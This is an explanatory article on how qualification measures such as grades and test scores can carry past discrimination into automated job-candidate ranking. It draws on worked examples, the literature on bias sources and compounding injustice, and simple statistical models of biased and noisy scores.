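# Whether grades, test scores and other job qualifications carry past discrimination into automated candidate ranking

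## How candidates are ranked and where bias can enter

Candidate ranking means ordering job applicants from most to least promising so that an employer can decide whom to contact, interview or hire. Employers usually rank on qualification measures, which are recorded quantities such as a grade average, a test score, a degree or years of experience. Software now does much of this work. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 250 artificial-intelligence tools for personnel departments and notes that the average job posting draws over 100 candidates. The paper divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (cutting the pool down), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation (rating, promoting and dismissing the people hired). Evaluation matters to ranking because employers use its records as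 examples when they build their next ranking system.

Grades, test scores and work histories come from schools, examiners and earlier employers, and some of these treated people unequally. Software that ranks candidates using these records may therefore carry past discrimination into a new decision, even without any mention of race or sex. It may also add a disadvantage that wasn't in the records. The two problems have different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the software does.

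### Scores, sorting and the cut

A ranker puts a set of candidates in order. The simplest kind, a score-based ranker, sorts them by a formula that someone has written. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) illustrate this in *Fairness in Ranking* with eight invented university applicants. Each has a grade average and two scores from the SAT, the American admissions test, all on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). An employer ranking graduates would do the same arithmetic. The table's two label columns come from a second version of the example, discussed below.

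| Applicant | Sex | Race | Grades | Verbal | Maths | Sum | Science label | Humanities label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | man | White | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| C | man | Asian | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| D | woman | White | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| E | man | White | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| F | woman | Asian | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| K | woman | Black | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
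| L | man | Black | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| O | woman | White | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The formula adds the grade average and the two test scores, and does not use sex or race. The admissions officer interviews the top four applicants, B, C, D and E. The four left out, F, K, L and O, include both Black applicants and three of the four women.

A yes-or-no classifier would treat each applicant separately. With a pass mark of 10, the same four would get through, and if F raised her total from 8 to 11, she would join them. In a ranking with four places, F's 11 would push E down to fifth place and out, even though E's record has not changed. Zehlike and colleagues call this dependence the crucial difference between ranking and classification. It also means that a mistake about one person can affect others. If a careless examiner took three points off F, E would get an interview only because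 of that error.

Someone also has to choose how much weight each qualification gets. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which an admissions officer weights grades and SAT scores equally, selects 500 applicants and finds 150 women among them after expecting at least 200. Changing the weights to 45 per cent SAT and 55 per cent grades meets the target. Women did score lower than men on the actual SAT, by about 25 points on average in 2014. The data don't determine which weights are correct. Weights can also be chosen in order to discriminate. The paper notes that admissions offices once gave a high weight to family ties to former students to hold down the number of Jewish students.

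Even among the people selected, order matters because candidates higher in a list get extra attention, an effect called position bias. Researchers often model it with a logarithm, so that the candidate at rank *i* receives attention in proportion to 1/log₂(*i* + 1). First place then counts for 1, second for 0.63, third for 0.5 and fourth for 0.43. Recruiters favour the top of a list, though researchers have not agreed on how attention declines with rank. Two equally good applicants cannot occupy the same place, so one of them gets more attention for reasons unrelated to merit.

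### How a learned ranker gets its rule

A learned ranker's scoring rule comes from past examples. Each example pairs a person's features (the recorded facts the system may use) with a label (the past outcome it learns to predict, such as a hire, an interview or a performance rating). The builders split the examples into a training set and a test set. A training program then searches for the function of the features whose predictions come closest to the labels across the training set. Next, the builders try the function on the test set, whose labels the program has not used. If the errors are small enough, they use the function to compute a predicted score for every new candidate and sort the candidates by that score.

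Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call the program that searches for a function the "trainer" and the function it produces the "screener". Most of the human choices go into the trainer: which outcome to predict, which features to supply and whose records to include. People tend to talk about the screener, though, because it is the part applied to applicants.

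The choice of outcome can greatly change the ranking. In the table, the science label stands for an applicant's promise in a science, technology or mathematics degree, and the humanities label for promise in the humanities or arts. On the science label, B, C and D lead, with E and O tied for fourth. On the humanities label, the top four are K, F, O and L, the same four applicants who were rejected when the ranking used the sum of grades and scores.

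Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, point out that an employer must define "good" as something measurable before a computer can look for "good" workers, and that reasonable people will define it differently. The computer then treats the examples it learns from as correct. If past managers rated disabled workers lower than others for equal work, the system will treat disabled workers as worse workers.

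Commercial systems often train on whatever outcome is easy to log. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn models that treat a member's job application or a candidate's reply to a recruiter as a positive example, though neither measures how well the person did the job.

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the job site Indeed has run both kinds of ranker in one product. In the older version, a language model judged each candidate against each of the employer's criteria, and a hand-set weighted sum combined the judgments. The engineers replaced the sum with a small language model, which they trained further on 200,000 pairs of jobs and candidates, each labelled from 1 to 5. Another language model supplied the labels, except where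 the site had logged what people did. In a live experiment that randomly assigned employers to one version or the other, the learned ranker cut the share of candidates who suited the employer poorly by 27.3 per cent. It also raised the proportion of reviewed candidates whom employers kept rather than removed by 7.07 per cent. The keep rate is better evidence because it comes from employers' behaviour, but it measures their reactions to profiles, not how candidates perform at work.

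Builders can only partly avoid bias by withholding race and sex from the features, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy carries information about group membership without naming the group. The maths score in the table is a proxy for sex, since all four men have a 4 or a 5 and all four women have a 2 or a 3. A ranker that never receives anyone's sex could still put the men first by giving weight to maths scores. However, a high maths score may also be a good reason to prefer someone for a science degree.

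Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover and found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also stand in for race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a useful feature must correlate with group membership before an employer should stop using it.

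### A definition of bias and three places it can start

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, set out the standard vocabulary for these problems, and its opening example is a ranking. In the 1980s two systems dominated airline bookings by American travel agents: Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, and Apollo, which belonged to United. Both gave preference to journeys on a single carrier. If a traveller flew from Phoenix to New York on American and then on to London, the system would list American's London flight above British Airways', although the traveller had to change planes either way. This always put foreign airlines with no flights inside the United States at a disadvantage. The display made the problem worse, because each screen held only a few flights and agents made about 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen.

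Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination here means denying someone a good, or giving them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Under this definition, a random glitch that ruins one person's credit rating is not bias because it isn't systematic, and neither is a lender's policy of always refusing people who never pay their bills, because it isn't unfair.

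*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes two cases of ranking by alphabetical order, one of the simplest methods. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers, so pupils at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also once supervised a university exam where alphabetical order had put about 80 students with Z surnames, almost all of them Asian, in one hall. This did not disadvantage them, because the hall was as good as the others.

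Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias into three categories by where it starts. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, restate these categories and complain that machine learning research has focused mostly on one of them.

Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices or attitudes and exists independently of the system. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate it with the maths section of the SAT in 2015, where the average was 428 points out of 800 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian. People often trace such gaps to inequalities that begin early in childhood. If unequal schools produced part of the gap, a ranker that adds up scores without a single error will carry that part into the list of people to interview. (Whether a gap of this kind counts as bias at all turns on the word "unfairly", and people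 disagree about it.)

Technical bias comes from a system's design or its technical limits. Examples include position bias and the bias caused by the airline systems' small screens. Wang and colleagues mention a newer source, the order of items in a prompt, which shifts the scores when a language model scores several items together.

Bias can also enter through an unlucky training sample. Zehlike and colleagues train a ranker on six of their eight applicants (B, C, E, F, K and O) and keep D and L for the test. Among the six, the men's science labels are 9, 9 and 7 and the women's are 7, 5 and 1. If the tie between E, a man, and O, a woman, is broken in E's favour, every man outranks every woman. D, a woman with an 8, and L, a man with a 6, do not fit this pattern, but they are not in the training data, so a ranker that learns the pattern will put L above D.

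Among all eight applicants, the men's average label exceeds the women's by 2.5 points. In the training set the difference is 4 points, so the draw of the sample added 1.5. Such a draw is not a rare accident with so few applicants, since three of the 28 ways to set two of the eight aside leave a training set in which no woman scores above any man. A sample of thousands makes this very unlikely, but it does not correct for records that underrepresent a group. An employer that seldom hired older people will have few records of older people doing well, however many records it has in total, and Barocas and Selbst expect a system trained on those records to undervalue whatever these successful older workers have in common.

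Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the users, the population or the state of social knowledge differ from what its designers assumed. Suppose a ranker predicts the science label perfectly, and a humanities department uses it to choose four applicants. It selects B, C, D and either E or O, and ranks K last, although K has the highest humanities label. Both Black applicants are in the top four by humanities label, but neither is selected. The records haven't changed, and the ranker still works as its builders intended. An employer who uses a tool built for engineers to rank nurses runs the same risk.

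Emergent bias is hard to distinguish from technical bias here. Simon and colleagues list algorithms developed for another context among the sources of technical bias. It seems reasonable to call the bias technical if the builders adopt an unsuitable method while designing the system, and emergent if an employer later uses the finished tool for a job it wasn't designed for.

### Telling the sources apart

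The definitions suggest identifying each kind of bias by the change that removes it. Preexisting bias exists independently of the system, so correcting the record should remove it without any change to the system. Technical bias should disappear when the builders change the sample, the label, the weights or the display, even if the record stays the same. Emergent bias should disappear when the tool is used for the job and the applicants it was built for.

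Kleinberg and colleagues propose a similar accounting for discrimination law. They attribute a gap between groups to the chosen outcome, the inputs or the training procedure, and whatever these don't explain to structural disadvantages outside the decision. They think this is easier with software than with a human manager, because an investigator with access can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the screener, provided the law requires firms to keep the training data and the other components.

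To apply the check to the first list, suppose that K and L went to badly funded schools and would otherwise have scored two points higher on every measure, up to the maximum of 5. K's total rises to 13 and L's to 11, which puts K second and L in a tie with D for fourth. The formula is the same, so the disadvantage in this example was preexisting. For the ranker with the unlucky sample, putting D and L back into the training set, with all labels unchanged, reduces the gap between men and women from 4 points to 2.5. The remaining 2.5 points were in the labels before anyone drew a sample, and the check cannot show whether they are fair.

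The supposed two points are hard to verify. Zehlike and colleagues stress that the qualities an employer or university cares about, such as intelligence or grit, can't be observed, and that a test score or grade only stands in for them. Nobody can look up what K would have scored at another school either, so in practice the correction has to come from an assumption, or from an event that changed people's schooling or grading and little else.

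Both repairs may also work on the same case. In Asudeh and colleagues' example, shifting the weights by five percentage points brings more women into the top 500, and erasing the gap in SAT scores should do the same. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine high-school teachers whose recommendation letters underrate pupils of one race. A training algorithm with data on race can detect that those pupils earn better college grades than expected from their letters, and can adjust its predictions. This change to the system makes up for the teachers' prejudice. A successful repair therefore shows where someone could intervene, but it does not prove that the problem started there.

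Stinson raises a related objection using Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes while people drove and reported them to the office that allocated repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so sent more reports. Stinson finds it hard to say whether this bias was preexisting, since the inequality came first; technical, since the app depended on certain phones; or emergent, since the designers misjudged who would use it. The check does not show which category applies here, because handing out phones, adjusting the counts for phone ownership and using the app only where everybody has a phone would each remove the disadvantage.

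Employers often use a supervisor's rating as the label, and the bias in it can be hard to classify. Fabris and colleagues cite research in which stereotypes about competence affect supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. If prejudice lowered the ratings, the bias is preexisting, since the supervisors had it before anyone trained a ranker. But suppose the supervisors honestly rate what they see, which is mostly who stays late. Someone who does excellent work but leaves at five to collect a child gets a middling rating. If the ranker's builders treat that rating as a measure of how good a worker is, they have quantified a loose human idea badly, which Friedman and Nissenbaum class as technical bias.

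To tell whether the disadvantage comes from prejudiced ratings or from a bad definition of a good worker, the employer could have assessors rate the same work on the same criteria without knowing whose it is, then retrain the ranker on their ratings. If the disadvantage disappears, prejudice was the cause. If it stays, the criteria are the more likely cause, and choosing them as the measure of a good worker was a design decision. If it only shrinks, the employer has both problems. This test has to come before any change of label, because replacing ratings with, say, error rates might remove the disadvantage in either case and so wouldn't identify the cause.

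Tenure, meaning how long an employee stays, is another common label, and it is even harder to correct. Fabris and colleagues note that groups who face more discrimination and harassment at work may leave sooner, and that a system trained to maximize tenure can then penalize them. Their short tenures are accurate and involve no misjudgment by a supervisor, so an assessor can't correct them by rereading the file. The correction would require knowing how long these people would have stayed in a workplace that treated them decently.

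## What it means for a qualification to carry past discrimination

Two hypothetical applicants, Walt and Ben, belong to different ethnic groups, W and B, and were equally able at age 11. The local authority had long spent less on schools in group B's neighbourhoods, so Ben had a string of temporary teachers and no advanced maths, while Walt had good teachers throughout. At 18 both sit an employer's skills test. Walt scores 70 and Ben scores 58, a typical gap between pupils of the two groups who were equally able at 11. A ranker that sorts by score puts Walt first.

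The 12-point gap is systematic because it follows group membership, but Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias doesn't settle whether ranking Ben lower because of the gap is unfair. Some consider a score unbiased if it accurately measures present skill, whatever produced that skill. Others consider a score biased if equally able people from different groups score differently. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that using even an accurate score can wrong people when doing so adds to an earlier injustice.

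### Accuracy as the standard

Suppose the test is accurate, and Walt really is 12 points better at the work. Someone who judges scores by accuracy will say that the injustice happened in the schools and that the test correctly recorded its result. Raising Ben's score to 70 would lead the employer to expect work that he can't yet do, and would erase the evidence of what the schools did. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) similarly argues that if an algorithm predicted outcomes no worse for a disadvantaged group than for everyone else, either the algorithm would be distorted or the disadvantage would not really be a disadvantage.

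Some writers define fairness and justice separately. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, distinguishes procedural fairness from distributive justice. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) treats fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that then allocates jobs or places. Under that definition, Ben's score of 58 could be fair even if it were unjust to interview only people who score above 60.

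The main objection is that an employer with accurate scores must still decide how to use them. Eidelson accepts that accurate algorithms will show gaps between groups but objects to relying on them without limit. Even an employer who knew for certain which applicants would perform best would mostly choose people from advantaged groups. This would sustain racial inequality, along with the stereotypes that lead employers to expect less of disadvantaged groups and lead members of those groups to invest less in their skills.

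Someone defending an accurate score can reply that when qualifications carry past discrimination, the problem is how society distributes jobs and schooling, and that calling the score biased confuses this problem with a faulty test. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that people have no positive duty to undo past injustice at every opportunity, and that collective action on the causes of a disparity would work better than a duty on software developers alone. But it also accepts that fair terms for sharing the burden could include duties on developers. The reply is therefore a better defense of the score than of an employer who uses it and does nothing else.

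### Equal ability and unequal scores

Suppose Ben's real skill at 18 is 62, but the test understates the skill of everyone in group B by four points, perhaps because its questions assume experiences that are more common in group W. Ben would score 58, while a member of group W with the same skill would score 62. People who judge scores by accuracy will agree that this is bias. Real tests can have this fault. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research that found SAT verbal questions worked differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

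The disagreement starts with what "equally able" means. If it means equally skilled at 18, four of the 12 points are bias and the other eight reflect a real difference in skill. If it refers to what Walt and Ben could do at 11, all 12 points are bias, including the eight that an accurate test would have shown.

Critics object that nobody can observe ability directly, so any claim that two people are equally able must rest on evidence other than the disputed scores. Defenders can reply that such evidence exists, such as work trials, anonymous marking, or later job performance, which the statistical test for differential prediction uses. That answers part of the objection, but each of these is another measurement and may have its own bias.

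Friedler and colleagues worked out which assumptions an employer needs to guarantee a fair result. Their model has three spaces, each a set of people or outcomes with a distance between every pair, so that similar ones are close together. The construct space describes people by the qualities that matter for the decision, such as knowledge of the job. The observed space describes the same people by recorded information, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as a predicted level of productivity or a yes or no. A ranker turns observations into decisions without access to the construct space.

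The paper defines two goals, and both compare the construct space with the decision space. Fairness means that any two people who are close in the construct space (at most ε apart) get close outcomes (at most ε′ apart), where ε and ε′ are chosen tolerances. Non-discrimination requires that the whole process, from real qualities to outcomes, not distort the distances between groups much more than it distorts the distances within them. The paper calls the ratio of these two distortions group skew.

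### What you see, and who is equal

Friedler and colleagues' guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption they call "what you see is what you get", which is that the distance between any two people in the records differs from their real distance by no more than a small error, δ. If the ranker then changes distances by no more than δ′, two people who are *d* apart in skill end up at most *d* + δ + δ′ apart in outcome. For example, with an error of one point at each stage, applicants two points apart in skill get outcomes no more than four points apart. The guarantee fails without a limit on the first error, because a ranker that treats similar records similarly will pass on any distortion in them. Even with the assumption, the guarantee covers only graded outcomes such as predicted scores, because a yes-or-no cutoff can fall between two people who barely differ.

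The guarantee of non-discrimination needs a different assumption, "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, though individuals may differ widely. If the ranker also gives each group nearly the same distribution of outcomes, the process as a whole cannot have driven the groups apart, even if the records badly distorted them. But if the groups really differ in skill, giving them equal outcomes can leave people in the more skilled group with worse outcomes than less skilled people in the other group.

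Scores alone can't show which assumption is true. The gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of a real gap in skill and a gap that the measurement added:

observed gap = real gap + measurement gap

The observed gap between groups W and B is 12. Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", the measurement gap is roughly zero and the real gap is 12. Under "we're all equal", the real gap is roughly zero and the measurement gap is 12. A real gap of eight and a measurement gap of four would produce the same scores. Testing another ten thousand pupils would give a more precise estimate of the observed gap, but it wouldn't show how much of that gap is real and how much comes from measurement.

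The mixed case, eight and four, seems the most realistic of the three, and neither method handles it well. A ranker that takes the scores at face value overstates group W's lead by four points. A ranker that equalizes the groups removes the whole 12-point lead, eight points too many. Friedler and colleagues consider a case like this, where two groups differ and the records push them further apart, and conclude that both methods discriminate. They also note that people who suspect the records are distorted often assume the groups are equal anyway, because they know so little about the construct space. In this example the right correction for present skill is four points, and finding that number requires evidence other than the scores.

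"We're all equal" can also mean that the decision-maker should treat the groups as equal even if they differ now, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. This reading leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes the assumption a moral choice about which differences should count, so no measurement could refute it.

Friedler and colleagues illustrate the choice with college admissions. A college might look for achievement at the time of admission, for potential at birth, or for what applicants would have been like if their class backgrounds had been equal. Each aim gives the college a different construct space. Walt and Ben are equal if the construct is ability at 11 and unequal if it is skill at 18, although neither one's score changes.

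### The reference qualification

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) ask researchers to name a reference qualification, the trait on which two people must match to count as equally qualified. They show that the amount of discrimination in a decision depends on which trait is chosen.

In their model, a manager sees an applicant's group and a signal, which is everything else on the record, and responds with an action such as a rating. Direct discrimination occurs when the manager treats two people with the same signal differently because of their groups. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between groups among people with the same reference qualification. Systemic discrimination is the part that would remain if the manager applied one rule to everybody. On average, therefore:

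total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Systemic discrimination can come from two sources. It is informational when equally skilled people from different groups have different signals, as when the test understates Ben's skill by four points. It is technological when people who matched on the reference qualification went on to develop different skills, as when worse schools left Ben eight points behind. Expectations can also cause the technological kind. If members of group B expect employers to reject them, they may see little point in training and end up less skilled, even if their schools were good.

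Suppose the employer suspects that the test is unfair to group B and adds two points to each member's score. The table shows how many points group B loses under each of three reference qualifications. Negative numbers are gains.

| Reference qualification | Direct | Informational | Technological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 18 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Skill at 18 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Ability at 11 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

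If the reference is the score at 18, the employer discriminates against group W, because Ben's 58 becomes 60 while a group W member's 58 stays the same. If the reference is skill at 18, the employer discriminates against group B, because Ben gets 60 while someone in group W with the same skill gets 62. If the reference is ability at 11, Ben is ten points behind Walt. Only the reference changes across these comparisons. The applicants, the test and the employer are the same.

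Bohren and colleagues describe a similar reversal with three imaginary economists who study a doctor's recommendations for cancer screening. The first gives Black and white patients identical medical files and finds some discrimination against white patients. The second gives the patients identical stories to tell the nurse who writes the file, and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds much more discrimination against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history. All three can be right because each holds something different fixed.

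An employer's options also depend on the source of the discrimination. Raising the bonus from two points to four would remove total discrimination among people with the same skill at 18, but it would increase direct discrimination against group W. A bonus does not work when the test is right on average for both groups but less precise for group B. Highly skilled members of group B then fall below the hiring threshold by bad luck more often, and some weaker ones get above it by good luck. According to Bohren and colleagues, the employer would have to collect better information about group B or ignore the extra precision for group W.

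Skill at 18 is a natural reference point for an employer who needs the work done now. Bohren and colleagues, who measured these components in experiments with hiring managers, note that using current productivity as the reference point fits the legal idea of disparate impact. Under that idea, a neutral requirement can be discriminatory if it shuts out one group without a business need, as in Griggs v. Duke Power. An earlier reference point suits someone asking how much harm the schools did.

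If members of group B more often choose to drop maths at 16, a reference qualification set at age 11 counts the effect on their skills as systemic discrimination. Researchers can exclude this effect by including people's preferences in the reference qualification, but some of these pupils may have dropped maths because adults steered them away from it. A reference at 11 also leaves out any unequal treatment before that age. The model doesn't determine which reference is right, but using it keeps people from arguing about "equally qualified" applicants when they mean different things by the phrase.

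### When an accurate score adds to an injustice

If the employer corrects the fault in the test, Ben scores 62 and Walt 70, and both scores are accurate. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the employer still has a moral reason not to hold the remaining eight-point gap against Ben. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women, from injustice that produces the facts being measured. Better measurement removes only the first problem.

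Hellman says that someone compounds an injustice when they treat it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and so make its victim even worse off. In one of Hellman's examples, Aliyah went to a school with unjustly low funding and lacks the skills employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills did not cause the injustice, and the state is more to blame. But the employer chose the hiring criteria and their weights while schooling was unjust, so it bears some responsibility for the further harm.

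Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Hellman accepts that employers have good grounds for wanting skilled workers, and that the principle might help only applicants who fall slightly short of their competitors. The employer does not need proof that an unjust school caused a particular low score, because people have to act on the best evidence they have. But the reason weakens as the injustice becomes less likely to be the cause.

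The idea that a qualification can carry past discrimination predates machine learning. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman draws on a 1969 case in which a US court barred a company's seniority system because it kept African-American workers out of better-paid jobs. Years of service are easy to record accurately, so correcting the records would not have resolved the objection.

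Some common examples are less useful for testing the principle. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) illustrates it with software that chose patients for extra care by their past health costs. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. But using costs to measure need is also a measurement error, so anyone who judges scores by accuracy would reject it. Aliyah's case is harder because she does lack the skills.

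Eidelson objects mainly to cases like that of an insurer who charges a woman more because her partner abused her. The insurer uses the abuse, and this may express some acceptance of it. An employer who tests for skill doesn't use the injustice of bad schools in that way, because the test would be just as useful if every school were good. Eidelson thinks much of the remaining unease about such tests comes from concern for anyone who is badly off through no fault of their own. If so, Ben, who scores 62 because he went to a bad school, has no stronger claim than an applicant from a good school who scores 62 because of a long childhood illness.

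Hellman answers that acting on the effects of an injustice is enough to involve the employer in it. Eidelson reports that Hellman thinks the two of them may simply have different intuitions here. The case of the applicant who was ill is a good test of readers' own intuitions, but it doesn't divide the two views sharply, because Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune.

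Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, proposes that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better. Suppose an employer rejects Ben because he has no driving licence, and that his schooling is not why he lacks one. The rejection does not compound the injustice of his schooling in Hellman's sense, but it further harms someone whom that injustice has left worse off. If the two rejections seem equally troubling, that favours Lippert-Rasmussen's explanation.

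Hellman's principle may also cover too much. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a policing algorithm that relies on historical crime data with one that processes video, and objects that Hellman's argument applies to both, since injustice helped to produce the crime rates behind each. In hiring, the principle would also apply to a work trial in which the employer watches Ben do the job. Hellman can accept this, because the principle gives only a reason against work trials, which other reasons can outweigh. But an employer can't use the principle to decide which of two accurate methods is better when both reflect the same unjust schooling.

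Eidelson would justify helping group B by the future harm of racially patterned inequality, which would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen innocently. So a member of group B who went to an excellent private school and narrowly misses an interview would have a claim under Eidelson's argument, since hiring them would help to break up the pattern. Under Hellman's argument, they would have a claim only if some other injustice had lowered their score.

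Hellman recommends that people who build rankers look for features that predict performance as well as the current ones but owe less to past injustice. They have to make this an explicit aim, because optimizing only for accuracy does not favor such features. Hellman also warns that past injustice may have shaped the substitutes too. Her example is a lender who replaces income with credit history, health and marital status, all of which job discrimination can affect. An employer who replaced Ben's test score with his university degree could have the same problem, because Ben's school may have influenced which universities would accept him.

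## Mathematical models of ranking on unequal scores

Scores alone can't show how much of a gap between groups reflects a real difference in skill, so mathematical models start by assuming an amount. The modeller specifies how skill is distributed and how the scores distort it, then works out who would be selected. This shows how much damage a given distortion would do, but only measurement can show whether a real test has that distortion.

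### Scores that are too low for one group

Suppose groups W and B have the same number of applicants and the same distribution of skill, a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test measures group W's skill exactly but scores every member of group B half a standard deviation too low. An employer ranks all the applicants by score and takes the top tenth.

If the cutoff is a score of *t*, applicants from group W need skill above *t*, and applicants from group B need skill above *t* + 0.5. Because the groups are the same size, the average of their two selection rates must be 10 per cent:

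[P(Z > *t*) + P(Z > *t* + 0.5)] / 2 = 0.10

Here Z is a draw from the bell curve. Solving gives a cutoff of about 1.07, and 14.2 per cent of group W and 5.8 per cent of group B score above it. Group B therefore gets 5.8 of every 20 places, or 29 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a looser and a stricter cutoff.

| Who gets a place | Cutoff score | Group W selected | Group B selected | Group B's share of places |
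|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | −0.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 40% |
| Top tenth | 1.07 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 29% |
| Top hundredth | 2.15 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20% |

The test is equally unfair in every row, but its effect grows as the employer hires a smaller share of applicants. The bottom row represents an employer who hires one applicant in a hundred. At any score *s*, the ratio of group W applicants to group B applicants is e^(0.5*s* + 0.125), which is about 1.1 to 1 at a score of 0, 1.9 to 1 at a score of 1 and 3.1 to 1 at a score of 2. A strict cutoff leaves only the high scores, where group B makes up the smallest share of applicants.

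The unfair test also slightly lowers the average skill of the people the employer selects, from 1.75 with a fair test to 1.70. Those selected from group B have an average skill of 2.00, compared with 1.58 for group W, because they needed more skill to reach the cutoff. Selecting the top tenth of each group separately would completely undo these effects, as would adding half a point to every group B score.

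Both repairs depend on the "we're all equal" assumption. Suppose instead that the test is accurate and group B's skill really is half a standard deviation lower. The employer would see the same scores, but taking the top tenth of each group would now lower the average skill of those chosen by about 0.05. Leaving the faulty test uncorrected lowered it by about the same amount, so in this model the two possible mistakes harm the employer about equally.

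### Scores that are less precise for one group

A test can also be right on average for both groups but less precise for one. Suppose again that skill has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that each score equals skill plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group W and 1 in group B.

Variances of independent quantities add, so group W's scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and group B's have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Group B's scores are more spread out, so more of its members score very high or very low. An employer who ranks candidates by raw score and takes the top tenth gives group B about 63 per cent of the places.

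An employer who knows about the noise will trust group B's scores less. The best estimate of an applicant's skill is the score divided by (1 + error variance), so group W's scores shrink to 0.8 of their value and group B's to 0.5. If one applicant from each group scores 2, their expected skills are 1.6 for group W and 1.0 for group B. The cutoff for the top tenth is now an expected skill of 1.02, so the group W applicant is selected and the group B applicant narrowly misses. Group B's share of those selected falls to about 37 per cent.

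Group B's raw scores are 1.26 times as spread out as group W's, and the correction reverses this ratio for the estimates. The table also includes a third method, which takes the top tenth of each group.

| Method | Group B's share | Average skill of those chosen | Chance of selection with skill 2, group W | Chance of selection with skill 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 63% | 1.36 | 78% | 65% |
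| Equal selection rates | 50% | 1.41 | 87% | 57% |
| Expected skill | 37% | 1.42 | 93% | 48% |

Under all three methods, a highly skilled member of group B has a lower chance of selection than an equally skilled member of group W. Ranking on raw scores gives group B most of the places, but many of them go to members whose scores overstate their skill. A person of average skill has about a 5 per cent chance of selection in group B and less than 0.1 per cent in group W. A group's share of the places is therefore a poor guide to its members' chances at a given level of skill.

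Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study an employer who ranks applicants on raw scores, either because the employer doesn't know the noise is unequal or doesn't want to use group membership. They prove that, in this model, selecting at equal rates from each group raises the average quality of those chosen, unless the employer selects exactly half of the applicants, in which case both methods give the same result. In the table, equal rates achieve about three-quarters of the gain from ranking on expected skill, and the employer doesn't need to know how noisy the scores are. If the employer selects more than half of the applicants, ranking on raw scores favours the group with the more precise scores instead.

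*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a college that knows how noisy each group's scores are and ranks applicants on expected skill. The college also knows how far off each group's scores are on average, so it can fully correct a shift like the one in the first example. It can't remove the noise, so the less precisely measured group gets too few places. The students admitted from that group are also less skilled on average than the other admitted students, whereas an uncorrected shift leaves the disadvantaged group's successful applicants more skilled. The two papers differ on which group loses places because they assume different decision-makers.

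*Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result. When two groups have the same skills and firms pay workers their expected value, the group whose records are less informative gets lower average pay at some firms and doesn't get higher average pay at any, even if no firm is prejudiced.

These results don't show which group's scores are noisier in practice. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that evaluators judge minority candidates less precisely because they have seen fewer of them, but they also cite tests on which men's and women's scores vary by different amounts. An employer could check by having two assessors independently rate the same applicants and comparing how often they disagree within each group.

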